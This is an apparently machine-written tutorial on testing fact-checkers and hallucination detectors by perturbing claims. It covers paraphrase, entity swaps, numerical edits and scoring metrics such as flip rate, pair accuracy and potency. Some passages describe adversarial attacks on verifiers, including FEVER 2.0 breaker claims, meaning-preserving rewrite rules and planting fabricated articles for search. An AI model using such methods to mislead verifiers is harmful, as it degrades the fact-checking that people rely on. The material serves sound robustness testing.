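# Perturbing claims to test fact-checkers and hallucination detectors

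## Claims, evidence, verdicts and the six kinds of perturbation

Automated claim verification is the use of software to decide whether evidence supports a statement, called the claim. The evidence may be a few sentences from an encyclopaedia, a set of web pages or a single document. The decision, called the verdict, is usually one of three: "supported" when the evidence establishes the claim, "refuted" when the evidence contradicts it, and "not enough information" when it does neither. Here, "verifier" means any system that does this, whether it is called a fact-checking model, a hallucination detector or a language model acting as a judge.

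One way to test a verifier is perturbation, a controlled edit whose effect on the correct verdict the tester knows in advance. The tester starts with a seed claim whose verdict is known, changes one thing, and checks whether the verifier's answer changes exactly when it should. We consider six kinds of edit: rewording the claim (paraphrase), replacing a name with one easily confused with it (entity confusion), changing a number or date (numerical change), adding a detail that needs a second source (multi-hop grafting), inserting a false assumption (presupposition injection), and adding something the evidence cannot settle (unanswerable wrapping).

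### From search to verdict

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification). *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) released 185,445 claims for checking against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. The claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" has the verdict "supported", based on evidence from two pages. One page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other gives that county's rank by population.

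A FEVER verifier has to find such sentences before it can judge a claim. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), most of the literature splits the work into document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification. The original baseline picked the five Wikipedia pages with the most similar wording to the claim, then the five most similar sentences from those pages, and passed those sentences to a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

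Search errors affect the verdict. On FEVER's development set, the 2018 baseline chose the right label 52.09% of the time with its own search results. The same judging model reached 80.82% when Thorne and colleagues gave it the gold evidence, the sentences that annotators had marked as deciding each claim. Many perturbation tests therefore skip retrieval and supply the gold evidence, so that a wrong verdict points to the judging step.

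### Checking against a source and checking against the world

A hallucination here is a passage of a model's output that its source does not support. Detecting one has the same form as fact-checking, with the output sentence as the claim and the source document as the evidence, so there is usually no need to search for evidence. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, distinguish fact-checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge, from consistency checking, which tests it against one document that may itself be wrong. In one of their examples, a summary sentence dates the development of the video game Space Invaders to 1970, where the CNN article had "the late 1970's". The article alone is enough to reject that sentence. If the article had also given 1970, the summary would have been faithful to its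 source but still false.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because FEVER also judges claims against a fixed text, Wikipedia. It avoids the labels TRUE and FALSE because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

The verdicts differ, though. FactCC, the verifier that Kryściński and colleagues built, has only two, consistent and inconsistent, so a summary sentence that contradicts its source gets the same label as one that merely goes beyond it. FEVER labels these cases separately. Training on one form of the task also doesn't guarantee success on the other. After training on FEVER, BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 52.07% on hand-labelled summary sentences. The measure weights both classes equally, so guessing gives 50%. FactCC, also a BERT model but trained on altered news sentences, scored 74.15%.

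Researchers now use the same kind of test on language models acting as judges. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) starts from a model's answer and alters its factual details in rounds, producing four fluent versions, each with more errors than the one before. A competent judge should score each version lower than the previous one.

### What accuracy leaves out

Ordinary accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the annotators' labels, and it does not measure how the verifier reached those verdicts. On FEVER's test set, the baseline got 50.91% of labels right, but only 31.87% when a supported or refuted verdict also had to come with the right evidence. More than a third of its correct labels therefore came without the required evidence. Part of that gap arose because annotators missed some valid evidence. In a hand check of 961 failed predictions, the baseline had found good sentences outside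 the gold set for 21.85% of the claims. Even when a verifier returns the right sentence with the right label, the sentence may not have led to the label.

A verifier can also learn patterns in the wording of claims. When Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to negate claims, most struggled to do more than add "not", so the team redesigned its interface to discourage this. If "not" appears mostly in refuted claims, a verifier can score well by detecting that word. Researchers call a pattern created by the way a test was built an artefact.

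A controlled edit helps because the two claims in a pair differ in one known respect. Suppose a verifier correctly judges "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film" to be supported. It may have matched only the film's title. If 2016 is changed to 2013 and the evidence stays the same, a verifier that still answers "supported" has not checked the year. This edit is label-changing because it changes the correct verdict. A label-preserving edit changes the phrasing but not the meaning, so if the verdict changes, it depended on the phrasing.

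Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, applied this idea to FEVER with 65 hand-written rules. One original claim was that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film Bullitt, which the evidence refutes because Peter Yates directed it and D'Antoni produced it. One rule rewords the claim as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which the evidence still refutes. Another inserts "not", so the evidence supports the new claim. All six verifiers they tested, including the top four from the 2018 FEVER competition, scored between 11.32 and 29.16 percentage points lower on the altered claims. Only the claims had changed, so harder or missing evidence cannot explain the drop.

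### One claim, six edits

Each example in the table below starts from the same seed claim and uses the same evidence: The Nice Guys is a 2016 American action comedy directed by Shane Black, and Black is an American who wrote Lethal Weapon.

| Edit | Claim | Correct verdict on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed claim) | The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film. | Supported |
| Paraphrase | The Nice Guys, an action comedy, came out in 2016. | Supported |
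| Entity confusion | The Other Guys is a 2016 action comedy film. | Not enough information |
| Numerical change | The Nice Guys is a 2013 action comedy film. | Refuted |
| Multi-hop grafting | The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film directed by a Danish screenwriter known for Lethal Weapon. | Refuted on an ordinary reading; not enough information under FEVER's rules |
| Presupposition injection | The sequel to The Nice Guys is an action comedy. | Not enough information |
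| Unanswerable wrapping | The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film whose writers finished the first draft on a Tuesday. | Not enough information |

The evidence contains no information about The Other Guys, so it cannot refute the claim with the swapped title. A verifier that can search Wikipedia would find that the film came out in 2010, and for that verifier the correct verdict is refuted. The correct verdict therefore depends on both the claim and the evidence, and a tester who assumes that every swapped name produces a false claim will mislabel items. The problem is common. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) reports that swapping the entity left 45.6% of one set of questions with no valid answer in Freebase, the database of linked facts meant to answer them.

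The Danish screenwriter example comes from *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020), which added the phrase to this same seed claim. Most readers would call the result false, because Black is American. FEVER's guidelines are stricter about calling a claim false. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and evidence that Shakira is a Colombian singer, they advise "not enough information", because a person may hold two citizenships. By that rule, an American director could also be Danish. A tester can avoid the dispute by adding an attribute that allows only one value, such as a place of birth.

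The problem in the sequel claim is the phrase "the sequel to The Nice Guys", which implies that a sequel exists without asserting it. Linguists call this a presupposition. A verifier that checks only the genre will find "action comedy" in the evidence and may well accept the claim.

### How edited claims became tests

FEVER's annotators wrote claims based on a sentence from a popular Wikipedia page, then mutated them in six ways: rephrasing, negating, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making the claim more specific, and making it more general. In the guidelines' example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes a claim about a visit to France under similar substitution, and a claim about a dinner for White House correspondents under dissimilar substitution.

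These mutations did not determine the verdict. Obama could have visited both countries, so the claim that he visited France does not contradict the claim that he visited Britain. Annotators therefore labelled every claim from scratch, without seeing the sentence it came from. A perturbation in the stricter sense must determine the new verdict by itself.

To train FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues sampled sentences from news articles and used rules to edit and label them. Translating a sentence into another language and back gave a paraphrase, which kept the label "correct". Swapping a name or number for another from the same article, changing a pronoun or negating a verb gave an "incorrect" sentence. This method takes little human effort, but some of the data is poor. One of their own examples turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a reader can reject without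 opening the article. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) adds that rules cannot easily imitate every kind of factual error, and argues that this limits what such a verifier can learn. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias and Propensity* (2024) later reused the altered sentences as a binary classification test for language models.

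The FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019 handed the editing to opponents. As Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, recount, builders first submitted verifiers, breakers then wrote up to 1,000 claims each to defeat them, and fixers tried to repair the damage. Breakers could try out small batches against eight working systems before submitting, and the organisers checked the claims for grammar and correct labels. (The contest had its own scoring rules, which belong with the other measures.)

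Among the breakers, a Columbia University team extended claims with facts from linked pages and rewrote dates, so that "in 2001" became "4 years before 2005". Another team fed text from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and had people label the output. A third used templates to write claims about the relative sizes of regions. Averaged over the eight systems, label accuracy was 51.64% on the 130 multi-hop claims, 34.18% on the 94 claims with altered dates and 16.12% on the 38 about regions. On nine paraphrased claims, the systems chose the right label 43.06% of the time, but none returned the right evidence with it. Nine claims is a tiny sample. All eight systems date from 2018 and 2019, so the figures don't describe later ones. Some of these claims also had no seed claim for comparison, so a failure on one shows that it was hard but not which feature made it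 hard.

### Other names for the same edits

The six family names don't come from a standard taxonomy, because none exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses seven types of edit. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) covers only numbers, with categories such as approximation and range, and separates variants that preserve the value from those that change it. The nearest equivalents follow.

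| Family | Terms in the literature |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rephrasing (FEVER); paraphrasing (FactCC); entailment-preserving transformation (Thorne and Vlachos) |
| Entity confusion | Similar substitution (FEVER); entity swap (FactCC); entity disambiguation (Hidey and colleagues) |
| Numerical change | Number swap (FactCC); date manipulation (Hidey and colleagues); numerical manipulation and temporal modification (Hu and colleagues) |
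| Multi-hop grafting | Multi-hop reasoning (Hidey and colleagues); multihop extension (Hu and colleagues) |
| Presupposition injection | False-presupposition or false-premise questions, in research on question answering |
| Unanswerable wrapping | Additional unverifiable propositions (Hidey and colleagues); unanswerable or "no-answer" questions |

The matches are loose. Entity disambiguation, for instance, involves a namesake. The claim "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist" is supported because it concerns the British campaigner, not the actress. Presupposition injection has no counterpart among FEVER's mutations or FactCC's rules.

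The families also overlap, because some are named for what the editor changes and others for how the edit affects the verdict. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) alters attributes, dates, quantities and logical relations. These changes resemble entity and number editing, but they are all meant to produce unanswerable questions. Its reviewers spent about half an hour on each of 25 questions to confirm that it could not be answered from the evidence.

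### Editing the evidence instead

All the edits so far change the claim. The alternative is to edit only the evidence. Replacing 2016 with 2013 in the passage about The Nice Guys changes the correct verdict on the seed claim to "refuted", and deleting the year changes it to "not enough information".

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of attacks and defences. It counts 53 kinds of attack, of which 38 target claims, 13 target evidence and two construct claim and evidence together. Of the claim attacks, 16 generate whole sentences and 22 alter words or characters. Existing defences address 13 of the 53. The survey leaves out work on tasks without a full fact-checking pipeline, so it covers fact-checking better than hallucination detection. Its coverage of language models is also limited. Those it discusses as verifiers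 under structured claim edits include Gemma 7B, Llama 3 and Mistral, which newer models have long since surpassed.

Some of the evidence attacks are security problems, such as planting fabricated articles where a search will find them. Others are closer to perturbation tests. Liu and colleagues describe one in which researchers removed sentences or phrases from gold evidence and tested whether BERT and two related models could detect that the remaining evidence was insufficient. The models were best at detecting a missing date and worst at detecting a missing adverbial phrase.

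Editing the claim takes less work than editing the evidence. Thorne and Vlachos kept the original evidence so that they wouldn't have to annotate new evidence. But a model that has read about The Nice Guys in training can reject the 2013 claim from memory and ignore the evidence. This matters more for language models than it did for the small verifiers of 2018. If the evidence is edited to say 2013 and the claim says 2016, memory and evidence support different verdicts, and the answer shows which one the verifier followed. The edited evidence is false, however, so a verifier that overrules it has made a mistake only if it was told to judge by the text it was given, as FEVER's annotators had to do.

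## Which verdict should change, and how answers are scored

A verifier can be written as a function V(c, e) that takes a claim c and evidence e and returns a verdict. A tester edits c into a new claim c′ and leaves e unchanged. If the edit is label-preserving, V(c′, e) should equal V(c, e), a requirement called invariance. If the edit is label-changing, V(c′, e) should equal the new correct verdict, which is called sensitivity.

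Invariance and sensitivity are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that returns "supported" for every claim is perfectly invariant but has no sensitivity. If there are only two verdicts, a verifier that reversed its answer whenever any word changed would pass every label-changing test whose seed claim it had judged correctly. Invariance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a verifier can make the same mistake on the seed claim and its paraphrase.

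Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, and the same two requirements apply. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 automatic measures of text quality this way. Contracting "we are" to "we're" should not change a score. Changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic" should lower any score for factual correctness. It isn't obvious how large the drop should be, so the researchers also asked people how much they would lower their own scores.

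### The transitions to expect

Three verdicts allow nine transitions from seed claim to perturbed claim. The four below cover most tests.

| Family | Supported → supported | Supported → refuted | Supported → not enough information | Refuted → refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Always | Never | Never | Always |
| Entity confusion | If the new entity also fits | If the evidence rules the new entity out | If the evidence doesn't cover the new entity | Usually, though a swap can make the claim true |
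| Numerical change | If the value stays the same (disputed for rounding) | If the value changes (disputed for a hidden number) | Disputed for a hidden number | Usually, though a new number can be the true one |
| Multi-hop grafting | If the evidence establishes the added detail | If the evidence contradicts the detail (disputed where several values can hold at once) | If the evidence doesn't cover the detail | Always |
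| Presupposition injection | If the assumption holds | Disputed if the evidence contradicts the assumption | If the evidence doesn't cover the assumption (disputed if it contradicts it) | Disputed if the assumption fails |
| Unanswerable wrapping | Never | Never | Always | Always, if the refuted part remains |

Rounding raises a different problem from the dispute over added details in the Danish screenwriter example. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, count "about 1000 dollars" as faithful to a figure of 1,025 dollars and "about 1200 dollars" as false. The label has to change somewhere between those two values, but no rule of arithmetic determines where.

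They also hide numbers behind "#" symbols and label the resulting claims false. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* does the same, on the grounds that omitting the value makes the claim false. But a claim that unemployment stood at "a rate of ####" gives no particular rate, so "not enough information" looks like a better verdict where the scheme has one. Where the only options are "true" and "false", "false" may be the least bad choice. A low score on such claims may partly reflect disagreement about the label.

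Philosophers of language have long disagreed about claims with false presuppositions. If The Nice Guys has no sequel, some hold that "the sequel to The Nice Guys is an action comedy" is false, and others that it is neither true nor false. A tester has to choose a rule for such claims and state it before scoring any answers.

The refuted-to-refuted column is mostly uncontroversial because adding details can't make a partly false claim true. It is also a weak test, since a verifier can pass it by rejecting everything. Moving from refuted to supported would be more demanding, but the tester has to correct every error in the claim. Aarnes and Setty made no such edits because a claim can be false for several reasons at once. Negation is the easy exception. It turns a false claim into a true one, as in "Phillip D'Antoni did not direct Bullitt."

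### Scoring a change of verdict

Liu and colleagues found no universal framework, with agreed models and metrics, for evaluating attacks on claims, so this section uses one example to define the common scores. The example has 100 supported seed claims and a paraphrase of each. A verifier that chooses between "supported" and "refuted" judges 80 of the seed claims correctly. Of the paraphrases of those 80 claims, it judges 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly. It also correctly judges 10 paraphrases of the 20 seed claims it got wrong.

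- Accuracy by transition is the share of correct verdicts among perturbed claims with the same expected transition. Here the supported-to-supported accuracy is 70%.
- The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, whether or not either verdict is correct. It is 30% here and should be zero. For label-changing edits it should be 100%.
- Attack success is the share of items first judged correctly that the verifier gets wrong after the edit. It is 20 out of 80, or 25%.
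- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which the verifier gets both members right, which is 60%.

Accuracy fell by only 10 points, from 80% to 70%, because the 10 lucky gains offset half of the 20 losses. Attack success excludes every seed claim the verifier got wrong, so it doesn't count those gains. Two verifiers' attack-success rates may therefore be based on different sets of claims.

Pair accuracy is most useful for label-changing edits. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one supported and one refuted claim. A verifier that always returns "supported" gets 100 of the 200 claims right but never both claims in a pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is 0%. A fair coin has the same expected accuracy, but it gets both claims right in a quarter of pairs on average, so its expected pair accuracy is 25%. With three equally likely verdicts, random guessing would on average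 get one claim in three and one pair in nine right.

Verifiers with the same accuracy can have different pair accuracies. If a verifier judges 100 pairs and gets 80% of the supported claims and 80% of the refuted claims right, its pair accuracy is 80% if all the errors fall in the same 20 pairs, but 60% if they fall in 40 different pairs. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* also separates wrong confirmations from wrong rejections, because a large imbalance between them helps identify the fault.

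### Contrast sets

Pair accuracy is a small case of a more general method. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that test builders slightly edit some of their items, usually so that the correct answer changes. An item's edited versions form its contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it answers every version correctly, and Gardner and colleagues' scores also require a correct answer to the original item.

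The edits have to be small so that they change the correct answer but leave any artefacts in the original wording in place. For example, in one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears in pairs where the first sentence implies the second. A model that relies on such an artefact gives the old answer to the edited item and gets it wrong.

This differs from the usual adversarial example, where an attacker searches for an edit that changes a model's answer but not the correct one. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also doubt that software can write the harder label-changing edits, since it would generally need to be able to do the task already. Writing the edits by hand is feasible, since each took one to three minutes for most of their ten datasets,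 or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

On yes/no questions about a passage, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, answered 86.1% of the original test questions correctly and 71.1% of the edited ones. It was consistent on 59.0% of the sets. That figure isn't comparable with pair accuracy, because the sets average nearly five edits each and consistency gets harder as a set grows. On film reviews, with one edit per review, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the pairs. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people to judge. All the models in the study date from 2020 or earlier.

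A contrast set can show that a model fails near a given item, but not that it is right everywhere near that item, because nobody can write every possible edit. Most contrast sets also test only sensitivity, so measuring invariance requires adding label-preserving edits.

### What an average can hide

Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so collections built from their work contain few true ones. Editing the claims in such a collection produces many that stay false and few whose verdict flips. In the invented test below, a verifier at first does poorly on the flipped claims, and its developer then fixes this.

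| Transition | Claims | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted → refuted | 900 | 882 (98%) | 882 (98%) |
| Supported → refuted | 50 | 20 (40%) | 45 (90%) |
| Supported → supported | 50 | 45 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 947 (94.7%) | 972 (97.2%) |

Before the repair, the verifier scores 94.7% overall even though it gets most of the flipped claims wrong, and those are the claims the test is meant to check. Always answering "refuted" would score 95.0%. The repair more than doubles accuracy on the flipped claims but raises the overall score by only 2.5 points. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* reports a real case with a nearly equal overall gain. In its Spanish test set, where 95.8% of items are false, retraining a small model raised accuracy by 2.45 points on claims with changed values, but by 23.36 points on the claims whose verdict had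 flipped.

Unreadable answers can distort a verifier's score. A scoring program may expect one word or a fixed format, which language models don't always produce. Suppose a verifier returns a readable verdict on 60 of 100 claims, and 54 of those are correct. Its score is 90% if the tester leaves out the unreadable answers and 54% if the tester counts them as errors. A second verifier that returns readable verdicts on all 100 claims and gets 80 right scores 80% either way, so it ranks below the first verifier if unreadable answers are left out and above it if they count as errors.

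Counting unreadable answers as errors can change a score substantially. On the flipped Spanish claims, the untrained version of the same model, Qwen3-8B, gave a readable verdict on only 175 of 717. It scored 73.71% on those, or 17.99% with the rest counted as errors. Some unreadable answers are just badly formatted. Under one prompt for the English claims, the program rejected 3,599 outputs, and 96.8% of them contained a valid label inside a longer response. Accepting those labels raised overall accuracy from 85.68% to 90.17%, but lowered accuracy on true claims that stayed true from 79.05% to 71.50%. A tester should therefore report the share of unreadable answers for each transition, and keep them separate from abstentions, in which the verifier answers but declines to decide.

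### Catching more by rejecting more

Many verifiers compute a number, such as the probability that a claim is false, and reject the claim if the number exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a verifier catch more altered claims but also reject more true ones, without making it better at telling them apart.

The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, displays this trade-off. It plots the share of altered claims that the verifier rejects (the hit rate, H) against the share of true claims that it rejects (the false-alarm rate, F), for every possible threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models act, gives the standard formulas for separating the two influences:

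d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. d′ measures discrimination, which is how far apart the verifier's numbers for altered and true claims are. (Discrimination is called sensitivity in signal-detection theory, but that term has a different meaning above.) c locates the threshold, and a positive c means the verifier is biased toward accepting claims. The formulas assume that both groups of numbers follow bell curves of equal width.

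Here are two settings of one imaginary verifier, both on the same curve:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Altered claims rejected (H) | 70% | 90% |
| True claims rejected (F) | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 80% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| c | 0.38 | −0.38 |

On a test containing only altered claims, the low threshold scores 20 points higher. The advantage disappears when the test also includes true claims. If errors on the two claims in a pair are independent, pair accuracy is also the same for both settings, at 63%.

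The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered claim gets a higher number than a randomly chosen true one, about 0.90 for this verifier. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, derives d′ from this area so that the result doesn't depend on the threshold. The study also tries to move the threshold by reversing the order of the answer options or telling the model that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts are AI-written, neither of which should affect discrimination.

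A prompt can shift the threshold by accident. Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered numbers to the prompt for Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, in its reasoning mode. The share of one type of altered claim that it caught rose from 78.24% to 90.14%, but the share of unaltered true claims that it accepted fell from 85.99% to 71.23%. By the formula above, d′ barely changed, from 1.86 to 1.85, so the examples mainly made the model more likely to reject claims.

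### Potency and resilience

The FEVER 2.0 contest had to score attackers as well as verifiers, and some attackers' claims were ungrammatical or wrongly labelled. Its two formulas come from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Let f(s, a) be the score of system s on the claims from attack a, as a number between 0 and 1, under FEVER's stricter measure, which also requires the right evidence (the FEVER score). Let r(a) be the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's rules. Then:

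Potency(a) = r(a) × the average of [1 − f(s, a)] over all systems s

Resilience(s) = the sum of r(a) × f(s, a) over all attacks a, divided by the sum of r(a)

Potency is the average failure rate multiplied by the share of an attacker's claims that are sound. Without this adjustment, an attacker could win by submitting nonsense, or true claims labelled false, because the systems' reasonable answers would count as failures. In the 2019 study, an automatic paraphrasing attack had the highest failure rate, 65.64%, but only 34% of a checked sample of its claims were sound, so its potency was 22.32%. Hand-written rules had a slightly lower failure rate, 63.16%, but 89.5% of their claims were sound, so their potency was 56.53%.

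Resilience gives more weight to attacks with a higher share of sound claims. If a system scores 0.6 on an attack with 90% sound claims and 0.2 on one with 30%, its resilience is (0.54 + 0.06) ÷ 1.2, or 0.5, whereas a plain average would be 0.4. Thorne and colleagues report that the system with the best ordinary FEVER score in the contest, 68.46%, came third in resilience with 35.82%. The most resilient system had a resilience of 37.31% and an ordinary score of 57.36%.

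The discount is crude because it reduces the total in proportion to the number of bad claims, as if systems failed equally often on good and bad ones. Suppose half of an attack's 100 claims are bad, and the systems fail on all 50 of those but on only 20 of the 50 good claims. The failure rate is 70% and the potency is 35%, but counting only failures on good claims would give 20%. If annotators have checked every claim, it is better to drop the bad ones before scoring. Potency also does not isolate the effect of an edit. In the 2019 study, unedited FEVER claims had a potency of 43.46% because the six systems already failed on many of them.

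## Rewording a claim without changing its meaning

A paraphrase changes a claim's wording but not its truth conditions (the circumstances in which it would be true). If a system gives the original and the paraphrase different verdicts on the same evidence, at least one verdict is wrong.

Paraphrase is therefore the control for the other five families. Swapping a name or changing a number also alters the wording, so the tester needs to check that the verifier reacted to the new fact and not just to the new words. If a verifier often changes its verdict after a plain rewording, its reactions to the other families are hard to interpret.

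Let V*(c, e) be the correct verdict on claim c given evidence e. Then c′ is a paraphrase of c only if V*(c′, e) = V*(c, e) for every possible e. This is stricter than the requirement for a label-preserving edit, where the verdicts need to match only on the evidence in the test. For example, evidence that describes The Nice Guys as a 2016 action comedy supports both the seed claim "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film" and the edited claim "The Nice Guys is a comedy". But the edited claim isn't a paraphrase, because evidence that the film came out in 2015 would refute only the seed claim.

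### Kinds of rewording

Synonym substitution replaces single words, such as "film" with "movie". A syntactic change rearranges the sentence, for instance from active to passive. Back-translation translates the claim into another language and back, which tends to change the words and their order. Colloquial restyling rewrites a claim as something a person might say in conversation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, turned "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" into "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

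Researchers often test misspellings alongside paraphrases, but a misspelling tests whether the verifier can recover the original words. It can also change the claim's meaning. In *FACTEVAL*, a large test of small edits to FEVER claims, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) swapped neighbouring characters in "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" and got "1979 aws the year no way out aws released", but kept the label "supported". Two of their models answered "refuted", which counted as an error even though the changed year makes it the better answer.

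Some testers look for rewordings that fool a particular model. Liu and colleagues list semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs) among the attacks on fact-checkers. Each rule is a general replacement, such as "what's" for "what is", that keeps the meaning but changes a model's answer on many inputs. SEARs find weak spots efficiently, but because the tester keeps the rules that cause errors, the failure rate is closer to a worst case than to the rate under ordinary rewording.

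### Generating candidates and filtering them

Kim and colleagues trained BART, a text-generation model from 2019, to turn encyclopaedia sentences into conversational replies. It produced more than 400 candidates for each FEVER claim, which then went through a series of filters:

- A word-overlap filter removed near-copies of the claim, leaving 96.2% of the candidates.
- A name filter removed candidates that had lost the claim's named entities, often to a pronoun, leaving 46.4%.
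- An entailment filter removed candidates whose meaning had drifted, leaving 6.3%.
- A style filter kept up to three of the remaining candidates, choosing those that most resembled real dialogue.

Annotators then checked every supported and refuted claim in the test set, and had to rewrite fewer than 1% of them.

The entailment filter is mainly what ensures that a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences that entail each other have the same truth conditions, so checking entailment in both directions is the natural test for a paraphrase. Kim and colleagues used a weaker test. They required the original to entail the rewrite, but the rewrite only had to avoid contradicting the original.

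That leniency allows a rewording to drop information. "The Nice Guys is a 2013 action comedy film" entails "The Nice Guys is an action comedy film", and the shorter claim doesn't contradict the longer one, so the pair passes. But the longer claim is refuted because its date is wrong, while the shorter one is supported.

Requiring full entailment in both directions would rule this out in principle, but it would also reject harmless conversational additions such as "I love that film". Entailment models also make mistakes. "Yes, I use something called firefox for my desktop browser" survived as a rewrite of "Firefox is a desktop browser", although the original doesn't entail anything about the speaker's habits. And because an entailment model does almost the same job as a verifier, it may reject the unusual paraphrases that a verifier would misjudge, which would make the test too easy.

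In a sample of 100 items, people's verdicts matched the intended label for 82% of the candidates that passed the filters and 50% of those that failed, compared with 96% of the original FEVER claims. The filters helped a lot but left enough bad items to justify the manual check.

Filtering rewrites by sentence similarity takes less effort but works less well. In *AtomEval*, a single-author preprint, Cen (2026) had annotators judge 420 rewrites that language models had written to mislead a verifier, and they found 217 invalid. In one example, the original claim wrongly dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, and the rewrite gives 2007, the year in the evidence. The two sentences can still look very similar, but a verifier that changes its verdict to "supported" is correct. Ordinary paraphrasing probably produces fewer invalid rewrites, since these were written as attacks.

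Another option is to have a language model check whether the reworded claim still answers the same yes/no question as the original, as *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) did. Of 191,817 claims restated to sound authoritative, 97.2% passed, compared with 80.8% of claims restated to appeal to a consensus. The instructions allowed extra information that supported the framing, which is too loose for testing a verifier because the evidence may not cover what was added. For example, "Experts agree that The Nice Guys came out in 2016" adds a claim about experts.

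Human review also has limits. Four language-technology researchers judged rewrites of 282 scientific claims for *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026). They considered 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals, but often disagreed about which ones had changed the meaning. A single reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a borderline rewrite preserves the original claim.

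### Where a paraphrase stops

One can test a rewording by looking for evidence that would justify different verdicts on the original and reworded claims. If such evidence is possible, the edit has changed the meaning.

| Original | Rewrite | Which entails which | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment was 3.5%. | Unemployment was about 3.5%. | Original entails rewrite | The rate was 3.6%. |
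| All the film's writers are American. | Some of the film's writers are American. | Original entails rewrite | One of its two writers is American and the other is not. |
| The film came out in 2016. | The film may have come out in 2016. | Original entails rewrite | The film came out in 2015 or 2016. |
| Black made a film in 2016. | Black made a comedy in 2016. | Rewrite entails original | His only film that year was a drama. |
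| Shane Black directed The Nice Guys. | The Nice Guys was directed by Shane Black. | Each entails the other | None |

Changing "3.5%" to "about 3.5%" weakens a claim, even though evidence that gives exactly 3.5% supports both versions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its verifier to treat the difference between an exact value and an estimate as part of the claim. It also forbids the verifier from silently adding words such as "always" or "only" to make a claim fit the evidence. By that standard, replacing "all" with "some" changes the meaning, and it can change the correct verdict from "refuted" to "supported".

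If its entailment model made no mistakes, Kim and colleagues' filter would accept the first three rewrites, because each follows from its original. It would reject the change from "film" to "comedy", which adds information. A filter that checked only whether the original follows from the rewrite would reject the first three and accept the change to "comedy".

The passive sentence draws attention to the film and the active one to its director, but no evidence could support one and refute the other. Switching to the passive can change the meaning of other sentences. "Every critic praised one film" can mean that each critic praised a different film, while "One film was praised by every critic" suggests that they all praised the same one. A program that converts active sentences into passive ones therefore needs to check for words like "every" and "one".

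An edit that fails the evidence test can stay in a test set as a label-preserving edit if the original and edited claims have the same correct verdict under the supplied evidence. If the system being tested changes its verdict, it has still made a mistake, but the new meaning may have caused it rather than the new wording.

### Damage to the search and damage to the judgement

When a verifier has to find its own evidence, rewording a claim can make it retrieve the wrong pages. Kim and colleagues measured this in 2021 with WikiAPI, a tool that looks up Wikipedia pages by matching words in the claim. It found the right documents for 90.0% of the original FEVER claims but only 72.2% of the colloquial rewordings. Filler words caused false matches, so a claim containing "yes" could bring up the page for the band Yes. The drop was smaller, from 84.0% to 79.6%, for a search method that compares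 learned representations of meaning.

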